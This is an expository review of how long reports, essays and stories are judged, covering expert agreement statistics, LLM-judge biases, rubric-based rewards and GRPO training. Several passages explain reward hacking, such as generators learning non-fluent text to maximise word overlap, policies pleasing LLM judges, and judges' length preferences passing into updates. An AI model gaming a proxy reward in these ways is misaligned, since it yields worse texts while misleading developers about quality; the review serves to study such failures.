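# Judging Long Texts: Expert Disagreement, LLM-Judge Bias and Reward Hacking

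## How does a quality judgement become a reward?

Large language models now write research reports, essays and stories that run to thousands of words. These texts have no answer key, so developers who want to compare or improve models ask human experts or an LLM judge how good each text is. An LLM judge is a large language model that developers prompt or train to score, compare or rank texts. The simplest request is for a general quality judgement, which is one overall verdict on how good a text is, with no separate questions about its parts.

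A judge's verdict can rank models on a leaderboard or serve as a reward, the number that training or selection is meant to increase. The model being trained, which writes the texts, is called the policy. A judge's mistakes do more harm when its verdict is used as a reward, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the judge scores highly, including texts it overrates.

### Why a report has no answer key

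*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) defines a task as verifiable when its correctness can be measured objectively against a definitive ground truth. In mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one, and in programming, it runs the code. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained coding models on rewards of this kind. For algorithmic problems, the reward was the share of test assertions that the code passed. For software repair, it was the share of failing tests that the patch fixed, or zero if the patch broke a test that had passed before.

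Two good reports on the same question can use different evidence, order it differently and reach different conclusions. A checker can confirm a report's dates and citations, but a report with no factual errors may still fail to answer the question, and a story may contain no facts to check. The reward for writing reports and stories therefore has to come from human feedback, a model of human preferences or an LLM's ratings.

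*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives some evidence that training on checkable tasks does not improve writing as a by-product. A small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored 26.0 on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended chat answers, before training and between 25.0 and 27.2 after training with a verifier. Training on chat prompts with a reward model (a model that learns from preference data to output a reward for a text) raised the score to 45.9. However, the answers were short, and because an LLM judge scores Arena-Hard, part of the gain is in pleasing judges.

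The reward for writing must depend on a judgement, and Li and colleagues argue that training can be only as good as that judgement. In their test, LLM judges preferred model-written sections of academic papers to the experts' published originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. Li and colleagues assume that the experts' sections are better. If they are right, a policy trained on those verdicts would learn to write less like an expert.

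### One report, from prompt to reward

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, trained systems that search the web and write reports. One query in their collection is a request to study which real breed most likely inspired the Cheshire Cat from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, what coat colours the breed has, and which eye colour goes with each coat.

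The policy starts by searching. It has at most ten turns, with up to five tool calls in each, and updates its notes, plan and draft as results come in. A judge then gives the finished report a numerical score.

The shortest way to do this is a general quality judgement. Lv and colleagues print a prompt for one. It gives an LLM judge the query and the report, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as things to consider, and requests a single score from 1 to 10. That score could go straight into training. Lv and colleagues kept it as a baseline and trained on a rubric instead, that is, a written list of criteria against which the judge scores the text item by item. A separate model writes between 7 and 20 criteria for each query and gives each a weight, from 5 for essentials down to −1 or −2 for errors. The judge rates the report from 1 to 10 on every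 criterion, a program rescales each rating to run from 0 to 1, and the reward is the weighted average:

reward = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

where w is a criterion's weight and v its rescaled rating. Take three invented criteria for the Cheshire Cat report: it names a breed and gives evidence (weight 5, rating 8), it matches eye colours to coats (weight 4, rating 5), and it avoids repetition (weight 1, rating 9). The rescaled ratings are 0.78, 0.44 and 0.89, and the reward is 0.66. Designs differ in detail. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and smaller rewards for format, citation quality and use of search join the rubric score.

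The simplest use of the 0.66 is selection. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n reports on the same query, the judge scores them all, and the developer keeps the top one without changing the policy.

Lv and colleagues and *DEEPRUBRIC* both train the policy with a reinforcement learning algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of reports on one query, eight in Lv and colleagues' runs. In its usual form, GRPO calculates each report's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the report's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the eight rewards average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.08, a report with a reward of 0.66 gets an advantage of +0.75. Training then makes the word choices in that report somewhat more probable and those in below-average reports less probable.

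The subtraction removes any generosity the judge shows equally to all eight reports, but a preference for the longer ones passes directly into the update. Each report also gets only one number, so the update reinforces or discourages a strong second section and a muddled fifth section equally.

Every score in this chain is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the quality that is wanted. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in ways that do not improve that quality and may lower it. The problem is older than LLM judges. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) recalls that researchers once trained text generators to maximise word overlap with a human-written text, and that the models learned to produce non-fluent language with high overlap. He connects this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Over-optimisation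 is reward hacking that develops over time, with the proxy still rising after true quality has begun to fall.

### What the judge has in front of it

The judge in the example looked at one report at a time, which is pointwise judging. In pairwise judging it chooses between two texts, and in listwise judging it ranks several. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses all three in LongJudgeBench, a collection of long texts with expert verdicts for testing LLM judges. Along with the text, the judge receives either the task alone or the task with a rubric, a reference, or both. A reference is an expert answer or source material that the judge can compare with the text. It can serve as a partial answer key, especially when the task has a definite final answer.

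Pointwise scores convert easily into pairwise verdicts, since the higher score wins. Converting pairwise verdicts into scores takes more work. GRPO needs a number for every report, and comparing every pair among eight reports takes 28 judgements, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Careful experimenters use both orders because of position bias, where the verdict depends on which text comes first. Reward models avoid these comparisons during GRPO training because they learn from pairs beforehand, commonly through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns choices between two texts into a score for each. They can then score one text at a time.

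### Agreement and chance

People usually decide whether to trust a judge by checking how often its verdicts match the experts' and how often the experts agree with each other. Percentage agreement is the obvious measure, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose two experts read the same 100 reports and mark each one acceptable or not.

| | Expert B: acceptable | Expert B: not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
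| **Expert A: acceptable** | 65 | 15 |
| **Expert A: not acceptable** | 15 | 5 |

They agree on 70 reports. But each of them accepts 80% of everything. Two people who accepted reports at random at that rate would both say yes 64% of the time and both say no 4% of the time, so luck alone would give 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

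The experts' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. At least one expert rejected 35 of the reports, but both rejected only 5.

If each expert had accepted half the reports, chance agreement would have been 50% and the same 70% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.40. The experts who compared reports for Lv and colleagues were close to this case. Their raw agreement was 71.4%, and the reports were shown in random order, which puts chance agreement near 50%. Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's for more than two raters, was 0.428, and the average Cohen's kappa was 0.412.

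Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the 100 reports above it is 0.07, about the same as kappa. Alpha is useful because it also works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with numerical scales. On a 10-point scale, it can treat a 7 against an 8 as a far smaller disagreement than a 2 against a 9, whereas plain kappa treats the two disagreements as equal.

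Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of texts they order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, two rankings that agree on 70% of pairs have a tau of 0.40, and a random ranking averages 0.

### What ties do to the figures

Suppose experts give four reports the scores 9, 7, 7 and 4, and a judge gives them 8, 8, 7 and 7. The judge never reverses the experts' order, but it matches them on only three of the six pairs, because it ties two pairs that the experts scored differently and gives different scores to the pair they tied. Chen and colleagues count a tie as correct only when the experts and the judge both have it, so the judge's accuracy is 50%. Accuracy rises to 60% if the pair the experts tied is left out, and to 100% if every pair tied by either the experts or the judge is left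 out.

Chen and colleagues also report tau-b, a form of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

C is the number of pairs that the judge and the experts order the same way, and D is the number they order differently. T₁ is the number of pairs that only the judge ties, and T₂ is the number that only the experts tie. The example gives 3 / √(5 × 4), or 0.67. The baseline also falls under the exact-match rule, where a guesser who never declares a tie would average 42% on these pairs instead of 50%.

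Lv and colleagues avoided the problem by forbidding ties. In their pilot studies, borderline pairs were the noisiest part of the data when ties were allowed, so they made experts choose and took the majority vote of at least three. But two experts who both find the reports equal will then disagree about half the time, which lowers measured agreement. Removing close pairs raises it. The creative-writing pairs in LongJudgeBench exclude ties and require a clear gap in the human scores, so agreement on them should look higher than it would on stories picked at random.

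### How long is long?

Most tests of LLM judges use short texts. Chen and colleagues measured the length of the texts in seven common benchmarks in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. 100 tokens make roughly 75 English words. The first seven rows below are those benchmarks, and the last six are the parts of LongJudgeBench.

| Texts | Mean tokens | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|
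| RPR | 94 | 89 |
| LLMBar | 106 | 49 |
| PreferenceBench | 177 | 168 |
| MT-Bench | 194 | 142 |
| RewardBench | 195 | 115 |
| RewardBench 2 | 312 | 265 |
| JudgeBench | 446 | 387 |
| Long reasoning analyses | 3,053 | 1,693 |
| Creative writing | 3,509 | 2,179 |
| Medical systematic reviews | 4,764 | 4,516 |
| Research reports, Chinese and English | 10,131 | 9,610 |
| Research reports, Chinese | 18,013 | 9,605 |
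| Scientific surveys | 28,758 | 35,949 |

A typical research report is therefore more than twenty times as long as the average text in JudgeBench, which has the longest average of the seven. The mean length of the Chinese reports is 18,013 tokens, but a few very long ones raise it considerably, the longest being about 158,000 tokens. The texts called "long" also vary widely in length. Half the creative pieces are under 2,200 tokens, so a finding about stories may not apply to reports.

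According to Chen and colleagues, longer texts also require the judge to assess overall organisation, consistency across sections, and coverage and depth across several subtopics. A 150-word answer needs little organisation. In a report, a figure in the second section may contradict one in the sixth, and a judge will notice only if it compares the two. Coverage is even harder to assess, because the judge has to know which subtopics belong in the report to notice that one is missing. A report can also cover every subtopic superficially, and a judge giving a single overall score has to weigh that breadth against the lack of depth. For such conflicts, Lv and colleagues told their experts to put alignment with the query first, followed by usefulness, completeness and coherence.

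Length also makes judging harder for people. Under the same guidelines, experts were told to read both reports in full and then reread them side by side, and were encouraged to average 10 to 15 minutes per pair. Two English reports of 10,000 tokens each contain about 15,000 words together, which take an hour to read once at 250 words a minute, so either the reports were far shorter than that or the experts skimmed.

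## Do experts agree about research reports and long answers?

In a study by Lv and colleagues, experts compared pairs of research reports and could not declare ties. They agreed on 71.4% of pairs. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI allowed ties in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* and found much less agreement. They wanted to know whether scores on the ScholarQA-CS2 benchmark match experts' opinions of the same reports.

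ScholarQA-CS2 uses 200 computer science questions to test systems that search the scientific literature and write reports. An LLM judge scores each report on four measures, and the overall score is their average. Answer recall is the share of necessary points that the report covers. Answer relevance is the share of its paragraphs that address the question. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they accompany, and citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

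### Five experts and 600 pairs

Hwang and colleagues hired five experts through a freelancing platform, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. For each question, an expert read reports from three of the six systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals for overall quality. The researchers told the experts to follow their own preferences. Judging one set of three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. Each set contained three possible pairs, so the 200 questions produced 600 pairs. Two experts judged every pair.

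The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, counting a tie declared by only one of them as a disagreement. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if these one-sided ties earn half credit, but half credit could raise it to at most 77.5%, because the experts differed on only 45% of pairs. Full credit could produce 82.9%. In that case, the experts picked opposite winners on 17.1% of pairs, and on another 27.9%, more than half of their disagreements, only one of them thought either report was better.

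Some of the 55.0% agreement is also due to chance. Two experts who declared ties at the same rate and otherwise guessed would agree on at least a third of pairs. On that assumption, kappa is at most about 0.33, compared with 0.41 for Lv and colleagues' experts.

The benchmark's overall score agreed with the experts on 51.6% of pairs, close to the rate at which the experts agreed with each other. It did better at ranking whole systems. Kendall's tau-b between the experts' ranking and the benchmark's was 0.40 for all six systems, and 0.70 without Elicit, a commercial research assistant that the experts ranked fifth and the benchmark ranked second. Hwang and colleagues suspect that putting every report into one format lowered the experts' opinion of Elicit. Within individual questions, tau-b was only 0.25. Averaging over many questions partly cancels the errors on individual reports, so the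 benchmark is good enough for a leaderboard, but training needs a score for each report.

### Why similar benchmarks report more agreement

Hwang and colleagues list the agreement between experts on similar benchmarks: 68% for OpenScholar, 68.4% for DeepResearch Bench and 84% for ResearchQA. They attribute the gap between these figures and their own partly to their strict treatment of ties and partly to the choice of systems. The other three studies compared only three or four systems, and experts find it easier to choose between systems that differ clearly in quality. To test whether the choice of systems affects agreement, Hwang and colleagues recalculated it for subsets of their own six systems.

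| Systems compared | Two experts agree | Expert and benchmark score agree |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| All except Elicit | 57.0% | 58.9% |
| The top three | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| The top two | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| One strong, one weak | 73.1% | 83.7% |

Experts agreed more when the systems differed in quality. The number of systems matters little by itself, since agreement was almost the same for the top two as for all six. Hwang and colleagues also list DeepResearchGym, which fits this pattern less well. It compared seven systems and reported a kappa of 0.87. Either those seven differed greatly in quality or something else about the study made its experts agree. Hwang and colleagues do not calculate how much of the gap comes from ties.

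In the last row, the benchmark score matches the experts more often than they match each other. This is possible because two experts can each make mistakes. Leaving ties aside, suppose each expert independently prefers the strong system 84% of the time. Two experts then agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), while a judge that always picks the strong system matches each of them 84% of the time. Agreement between experts is therefore not an upper limit on how well a judge can do.

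Including a weak system in a benchmark can raise the agreement between experts. In training, the reports being compared come from a single policy and are probably more alike than reports from a strong system and a weak one, so experts would probably agree about them less than 73.1% of the time.

### Specialists and near-specialists

In the main experiment, Hwang and colleagues assigned questions at random, so an expert could receive a topic far from their own work. They then ran two smaller experiments with better-matched questions. In the near-expert setting, four experts each chose five questions in or near their field. In the deep-expert setting, all five experts wrote five questions each on topics they knew very well. The benchmark's overall score matched the experts' preferences on 65.0% of 60 pairs in the near-expert setting and 57.3% of 75 pairs in the deep-expert setting.

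Hwang and colleagues conclude that the LLM judge can imitate a general researcher but lacks the knowledge to imitate a specialist, who knows the literature and has more exact expectations of how well a report should support each claim. In line with this, agreement between the judge and the experts on citation recall fell from 63.3% to 53.3%. But agreement on relevance rose from 43.3% to 54.7%, and agreement on the other two measures barely changed.

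A follow-up gives their explanation some support. The experts reviewed 151 passages where they and the judge had disagreed about relevance, and they could often see the judge's reasoning. They could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's or call the difference subjective. In both settings they kept their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts switched more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. The judge may therefore match near-experts better partly because they are less sure of their answers.

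The difference between 65.0% and 57.3% could be due to chance. Its standard error is about 8 points even if all the pairs are independent, and they are not, because each set of three reports supplies three pairs. The deep-expert setting also added an expert and replaced Elicit with another system, Falcon. Dropping Elicit had raised agreement in the main experiment, so replacing it probably does not explain the fall. Agreement does not simply decline with expertise either, since the random assignment gave the lowest figure, 51.6%. In both smaller experiments, the experts scored each report on the benchmark's four measures before ranking the reports, which may have influenced their rankings towards those measures.

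### What experts value in an answer

The experts had both ranked the reports and scored them on the four measures, so Hwang and colleagues could check which measures matched each expert's preferences. One expert, pseudonym FancyFox, preferred reports they had rated high on relevance and coverage. Another, WoolyCat, had preferences that followed citation recall and relevance. The experts also differed in how closely their rankings followed qualities outside the benchmark, such as organisation and flow.

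Hwang and colleagues take this to mean that each expert has a personal standard for a good report. However, no expert contributed more than 30 pairs to the comparison. A correlation from 30 pairs has a standard error of nearly 0.2, so five people with identical standards would still show somewhat different profiles.

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in seven fields, from biology to law, to compare pairs of answers to questions from an online forum. In some pairs, people had written both answers, and in the others GPT-3 had written one. The experts chose the better answer in each pair and explained why in a paragraph, giving 260 judgements of 140 pairs. These "long-form" answers averaged only about 100 words, so judging them didn't require the stamina that reading a report does.

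Pairs of experts agreed about 80% of the time. In the fields where Xu and colleagues could calculate Fleiss' kappa, each with two or three experts, it ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. They also compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 from non-experts in an earlier study. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the non-experts 20 times. Completeness decided the choice for experts twice as often as for non-experts, who cared more about concise and specific answers. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups. Experts chose the longer answer in 68% of pairs, but completeness may explain some of that, since more complete answers are usually longer.

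Such reasons can conflict, as they did over a physics question about how a loudspeaker can vibrate at several frequencies at once. One answer compared sound to colliding ocean waves. One expert rejected it because ocean waves are transverse while sound waves are longitudinal. Another preferred it because the comparison made the idea easy to understand. Both experts described the answer fairly, but they disagreed over whether accuracy or clarity should count for more. Xu and colleagues argue from such cases that a general quality judgement has little meaning because it hides how the expert weighed these qualities.

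An expert can also choose first and think of reasons afterward. If so, those reasons would be a poor guide to the expert's next verdict.

### Can experts state their own standards?

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an expert's stated criteria help a model reproduce that expert's scores. The study used business proposals from PBIG 2025, a shared task in which systems turned patents into product ideas. Nine experts had scored the proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They also completed a questionnaire about their professional background, criteria for each quality and reasoning on some examples.

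Lin and colleagues used AlphaEdit, a technique that makes targeted changes to a model's weights, to add this information to Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. With the background information alone, the edited model matched the expert's score exactly in 20% to 39% of cases, depending on the expert. Adding the expert's criteria lowered the rate of exact matches for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. Lin and colleagues suggest that much of expert judgement is tacit, so experts cannot fully put it into words.

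Most of the changes are small. Six of the seven falls are below 5 percentage points, and the largest is 13.3. The test sets contain 438 proposals, or about 49 per expert, so if each proposal counts once, a fall of 3 points is one or two proposals. Of the nine matches, seven fell, one rose and one did not change. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least seven of the eight changes would go the same way about 7% of the time.

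A poor match can have causes other than tacit knowledge. A model with 8 billion parameters may be unable to use detailed criteria that a larger model or a human colleague could follow. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for near misses, so a model that always scores one point too high gets 0%, even though it ranks the proposals exactly as the expert does. The experts completed the questionnaire after scoring the proposals, so their answers may describe the criteria they wish they had used. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this last problem and the limits of testing a single model.

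Their results for individual qualities are also hard to interpret. The edited model matched experts about 36% of the time on technical validity and only 4% on innovativeness. Lin and colleagues explain that a reader can judge technical validity from the proposal, while innovativeness requires outside knowledge and value judgements. But they first give market size as an example of a quality that often needs outside knowledge, then list it, with a match of 34%, among those a reader can judge from the text.

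Lin and colleagues also claim that experts' standards change over time. When experts scored some proposals again after about three months, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point and 25.0% fell by one point. Lin and colleagues do not state how many proposals or experts were involved, and the percentages could come from as few as eight scores (three, three and two). Even with more scores, two rounds cannot separate a changed standard from ordinary imprecision, because an expert who hesitates between a 3 and a 4 will often move by one point with the same standard, and the moves here went in both directions. The result shows that a single score is unstable, but it is weak evidence that experts' standards change.

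### Two committees for the same paper

Peer review offers a larger test, on texts closer in length to a research report. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, secretly sent about 10% of the submissions to two committees, each with its own reviewers and chairs. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, compared the committees' decisions on 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203 of them (23.0%). Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%, so kappa is about 0.34. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

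The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. In making these choices, they also considered a paper's appeal to a broad audience, which may depend more on taste than its quality does. A judge in best-of-n sampling has a similar task, because it must pick the best of several answers.

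Many of the split decisions were close. The disagreement falls from 23.0% to 16.0% if a borderline acceptance counts as agreeing with a rejection, and a borderline rejection as agreeing with an ordinary acceptance. The organisers also showed chairs the other committee's reviews and received comments on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

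Chairs also described cases where one committee found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. In these cases the committees disagreed because one had overlooked a fact, not because their tastes differed or the decision was close. Such oversights are likely to be more common in longer texts, and the risk applies as much to experts who skim a report as to reviewers who skim a paper.

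The 2021 experiment repeated one from 2014, when two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, used the 2014 scores to estimate where disagreement comes from. Their model divides each score into three parts:

score = quality of the paper + severity of the reviewer + this reviewer's opinion of this paper

The estimated variances are 1.28 for paper quality, 0.24 for reviewer severity and 1.27 for individual opinion. Differences in severity therefore explain little of the disagreement, which is mostly about particular papers. Once severity is removed, individual opinion accounts for about half of the remaining variance.

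The true share may be higher. Cortes and Lawrence found a correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores and consider it consistent with an even split. But averaging three reviewers should cancel much of their individual opinion, so if their opinions were independent, the correlation would be 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75. One likely reason for the lower figure is that reviewers on the same committee influence each other, and the model counts their shared opinion as part of the paper's quality. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) uses public review scores to estimate that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers at ICLR, another machine learning conference, between 2017 and 2025, and warns that discussion among reviewers lowers such estimates for the same reason.

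### Noise or different standards?

People commonly read these disagreements as either noise or differences in standards. If experts share a standard but apply it imprecisely, averaging more verdicts brings the result closer to that standard. If they hold different standards, averaging more verdicts gives a more precise estimate of a compromise that possibly no expert holds.

The peer-review model cannot separate a reviewer's lasting opinion from a passing mood, because no reviewer scored the same paper twice. Its variance of 1.27 includes both. The number of close calls does not settle the question either, because when two reports are almost equal, a slight lapse of attention or a slight preference for citations over coverage can reverse the verdict.

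A better test is to ask the same expert twice. If disagreement is only noise, experts should contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from researchers who compared two models' answers to questions about the scientific literature. For 400 of these comparisons, a second expert with a similar background also voted, and the original expert voted again after at least two weeks. The second expert agreed with the first 82% of the time, while the original experts agreed with their own earlier votes 94% of the time.

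Experts therefore disagreed with each other on 18% of comparisons and with themselves on 6%. If we take these rates at face value, about a third of the disagreement between experts is noise and the rest reflects lasting differences. The gap was widest in the humanities and social sciences, where experts agreed with each other on 78% of comparisons and with themselves on 96%. It was narrowest in healthcare, where the rates were 87% and 91%. Some experts may have remembered their first vote, which would make them look more consistent than they are. The answers were also shorter than full research reports, and experts may be less consistent when they have to reread 10,000 tokens. Still, noise alone could explain the results only if memory accounted for most of the gap.

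Experts can disagree persistently because their values differ, or because one of them wrongly believes a claim and makes the same mistake twice. Looking at what they disagree about helps to distinguish these cases. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), two scientists independently assessed 908 comments from peer reviews of 27 papers. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a comment was correct and whether it had enough evidence, but only moderately on how significant it was. The size of this contrast is uncertain, because significance had three levels while the other two questions were yes-or-no, and two ways of correcting for chance agreement gave quite different values. But the contrast matches the loudspeaker example, where the experts disagreed about how much an inaccuracy should count.

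For long informative texts, the evidence favours a mixed explanation for disagreement, with different standards playing a large part. It also suggests that Hwang and colleagues' instruction to follow personal preferences kept agreement low. *LFQA-E* (2024), a collection for testing judges of long answers, instead gave its ten annotators written criteria and a reference for every question. They could begin only after reaching 90% consistency on 35 trial records, and they judged mainly factual accuracy and completeness.

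Such training can remove disagreement by setting one standard in advance, but it cannot show that the standard is good. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers based on the number of references in each. The committees would agree but still choose the wrong papers.

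## Do experts agree about essays and stories?

*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) reports a study by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a US test publisher. The researchers wanted to see how much readers from different fields differ when nobody controls the grading. They had 53 English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives grade the same 300 papers on a nine-point scale. The papers were by college freshmen of widely varying ability.

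### Fifty-three readers and five schools of thought

Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades. This is partly due to the number of readers. If the grades had a standard deviation of two points and any two readers' grades correlated at 0.80, which is high, 53 readers would still give a typical paper about five different grades.

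The median correlation between readers is more informative, and it was only 0.31. If the grades roughly followed a bell curve, two typical readers would rank a random pair of papers the same way about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is below the 71.4% for Lv and colleagues' experts, although the freshmen's wide range of ability should have made agreement easier.

Diederich and colleagues then used factor analysis, which groups readers whose grades tend to rise and fall together. They found a substantial core of agreement on the papers' general merit and five "schools of thought" that explained most of the systematic differences in standards. Later writers on assessment usually label the schools by what their members cared about most: ideas, organisation, wording, mechanics such as spelling and punctuation, and "flavour", or personal style. More than half of the variation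 in grades was either random or due to individual readers' preferences. That figure combines the two, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement was random.

An earlier ETS study, Torgerson and Green's *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (1950), found weaker signs of such schools. It analysed 20 readers' grades for 38 essays and found one large general factor and three weak groups that could have arisen by chance. The later study used far more readers and essays, so its groups are less likely to be due to chance.

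The schools did not simply match the readers' professions. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with others in their own field. English teachers may apply a standard that other educated readers partly share, or their grades may just have less random variation, which would raise their correlation with everyone else's.

### Training readers to agree

Averaging the scores of more readers is one remedy for disagreement. If the scores of individual readers correlate at 0.31, an examination needs about nine readers per paper for the average scores of two separate panels to correlate at 0.80. Few examinations can pay for that many, so large essay tests came to rely on training readers instead.

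The usual method is holistic scoring, in which a reader gives the whole essay one score after a single quick reading. Senior readers agree on a scale and choose sample essays to illustrate each point on it. The other readers score the samples, compare their scores with the official ones and discuss the differences until they apply the scale in the same way. During marking, supervisors recheck some scores, and another reader often settles any large gap between two scores for the same essay. A lawyer who cares about ideas and an editor who cares about wording can then give the same essay a 4, because both match it to the samples.

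Trained readers can still agree with each other when the scale they use is poor. In *Criteria for Grading Student Writing Quality*, Thompson accepts that English teachers agree consistently when they quickly sort papers by general impression, but he objects that nobody knows which qualities they base the sorting on.

Fast reading makes this worry more serious. *The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions* (Gardiner, 2004) describes critics who argue that holistic raters read hastily and let first impressions determine the score. If so, some of the agreement may come from features readers notice in the opening lines.

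Essay scores can be checked against other measures of ability, but early attempts were not reassuring. *Measurement of Writing Ability at the College-Entrance Level* (Huddleston, 1952) could not show that essay questions measured anything beyond the verbal ability that objective questions also measured. *Linear Models of Writing Assessments* (Breland, Grandy and colleagues, 1984) modelled English professors' judgements and compared the models with students' high-school English grades, among other criteria. These grades are useful evidence because they come from outside the test, but the teachers who award them may overlook the same things as the professors.

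### Fourteen questions about a story

Fiction has no examination board to set a grading scale. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) had experts answer 14 yes-or-no questions about each story instead of grading it. Eight people with backgrounds in creative writing helped devise the questions. One is whether the writer makes the fictional world believable at the sensory level, and another is whether the story has both a surface meaning and a subtext. Each "yes" counts as a pass, and the story's creativity score is the number of passes.

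The researchers collected 12 stories from *The New Yorker*, each between 1,000 and 2,400 words. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 a one-sentence summary of each plot and asked each model to write its own version. They then had the models expand these versions until they were nearly as long as the originals. Ten new experts, including lecturers, literary agents and writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree, judged the resulting 48 stories. Three experts read each group of four stories without knowing who had written them. They answered the 14 questions for every story and then ranked the four by personal preference.

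The experts' agreement on individual questions, measured by Fleiss' kappa, averaged 0.41. It ranged from 0.27, for whether the story was coherent and whether it balanced scene and summary well, to 0.66, for originality of theme and for subtext. The experts agreed more on the total number of questions a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69, so Chakrabarty and colleagues recommend using all 14 questions together.

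However, the choice of stories made agreement much easier. *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, compared with 30.0% for Claude's, 27.9% for GPT-4's and 8.7% for GPT-3.5's. If the experts had passed stories at random, using each source's actual pass rate on each test, kappa would still have averaged about 0.40, almost exactly the observed value. The experts clearly agreed that the magazine's stories were better than the models'. The averages are little evidence that they agreed about which of GPT-4's 12 stories was best, although agreement on originality of theme was well above what differences between the sources alone would produce.

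The totals also suggest that each expert's 14 answers were not independent. If they were, the same assumption would give a correlation of about 0.9 between two experts' totals. The actual correlation is lower, at 0.69, probably because an expert who liked a story more than the others did passed it on several tests at once. The experts read each story in full before answering, so they could have formed an overall impression first.

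In the final ranking, the *New Yorker* story came first in 32 of 36 assessments. Two experts who read the same group of stories must therefore have chosen the same favourite between 78% and 94% of the time. This is high agreement for a purely personal preference, but the experts were choosing between a professional author's story and stories by three 2023 models. The gap in quality made agreement easier, just as it did for Hwang and colleagues' strong and weak systems.

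### Expert and lay taste in fiction

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a later experiment that included ordinary readers as well as experts. MFA-trained writers and language models wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. The readers were 28 MFA-trained experts, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online. They saw one human and one AI excerpt in random order, without labels, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style.

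In the prompted condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, with some examples. In the fine-tuned condition, the researchers further trained a separate ChatGPT model for each of 30 authors, using that author's complete works.

| Readers and question | AI chosen, prompted | AI chosen, fine-tuned | Kappa, prompted | Kappa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
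| Experts, writing quality | 27% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Experts, match with author's style | 29% | 74% | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| General readers, match with author's style | 51% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The percentages for prompted text were converted from odds ratios. On writing quality, the experts preferred the human excerpt by a little less than three to one. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the experts' odds ratio of 0.13 as a roughly eightfold preference for human writing, but their ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. In a choice between two texts, this squares the ordinary odds.

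Experts preferred the human writers to prompted models, while general readers preferred the models. Training a model on the general readers' choices would therefore move it away from what the experts preferred. When the models were fine-tuned, both groups preferred the AI text, general readers more strongly.

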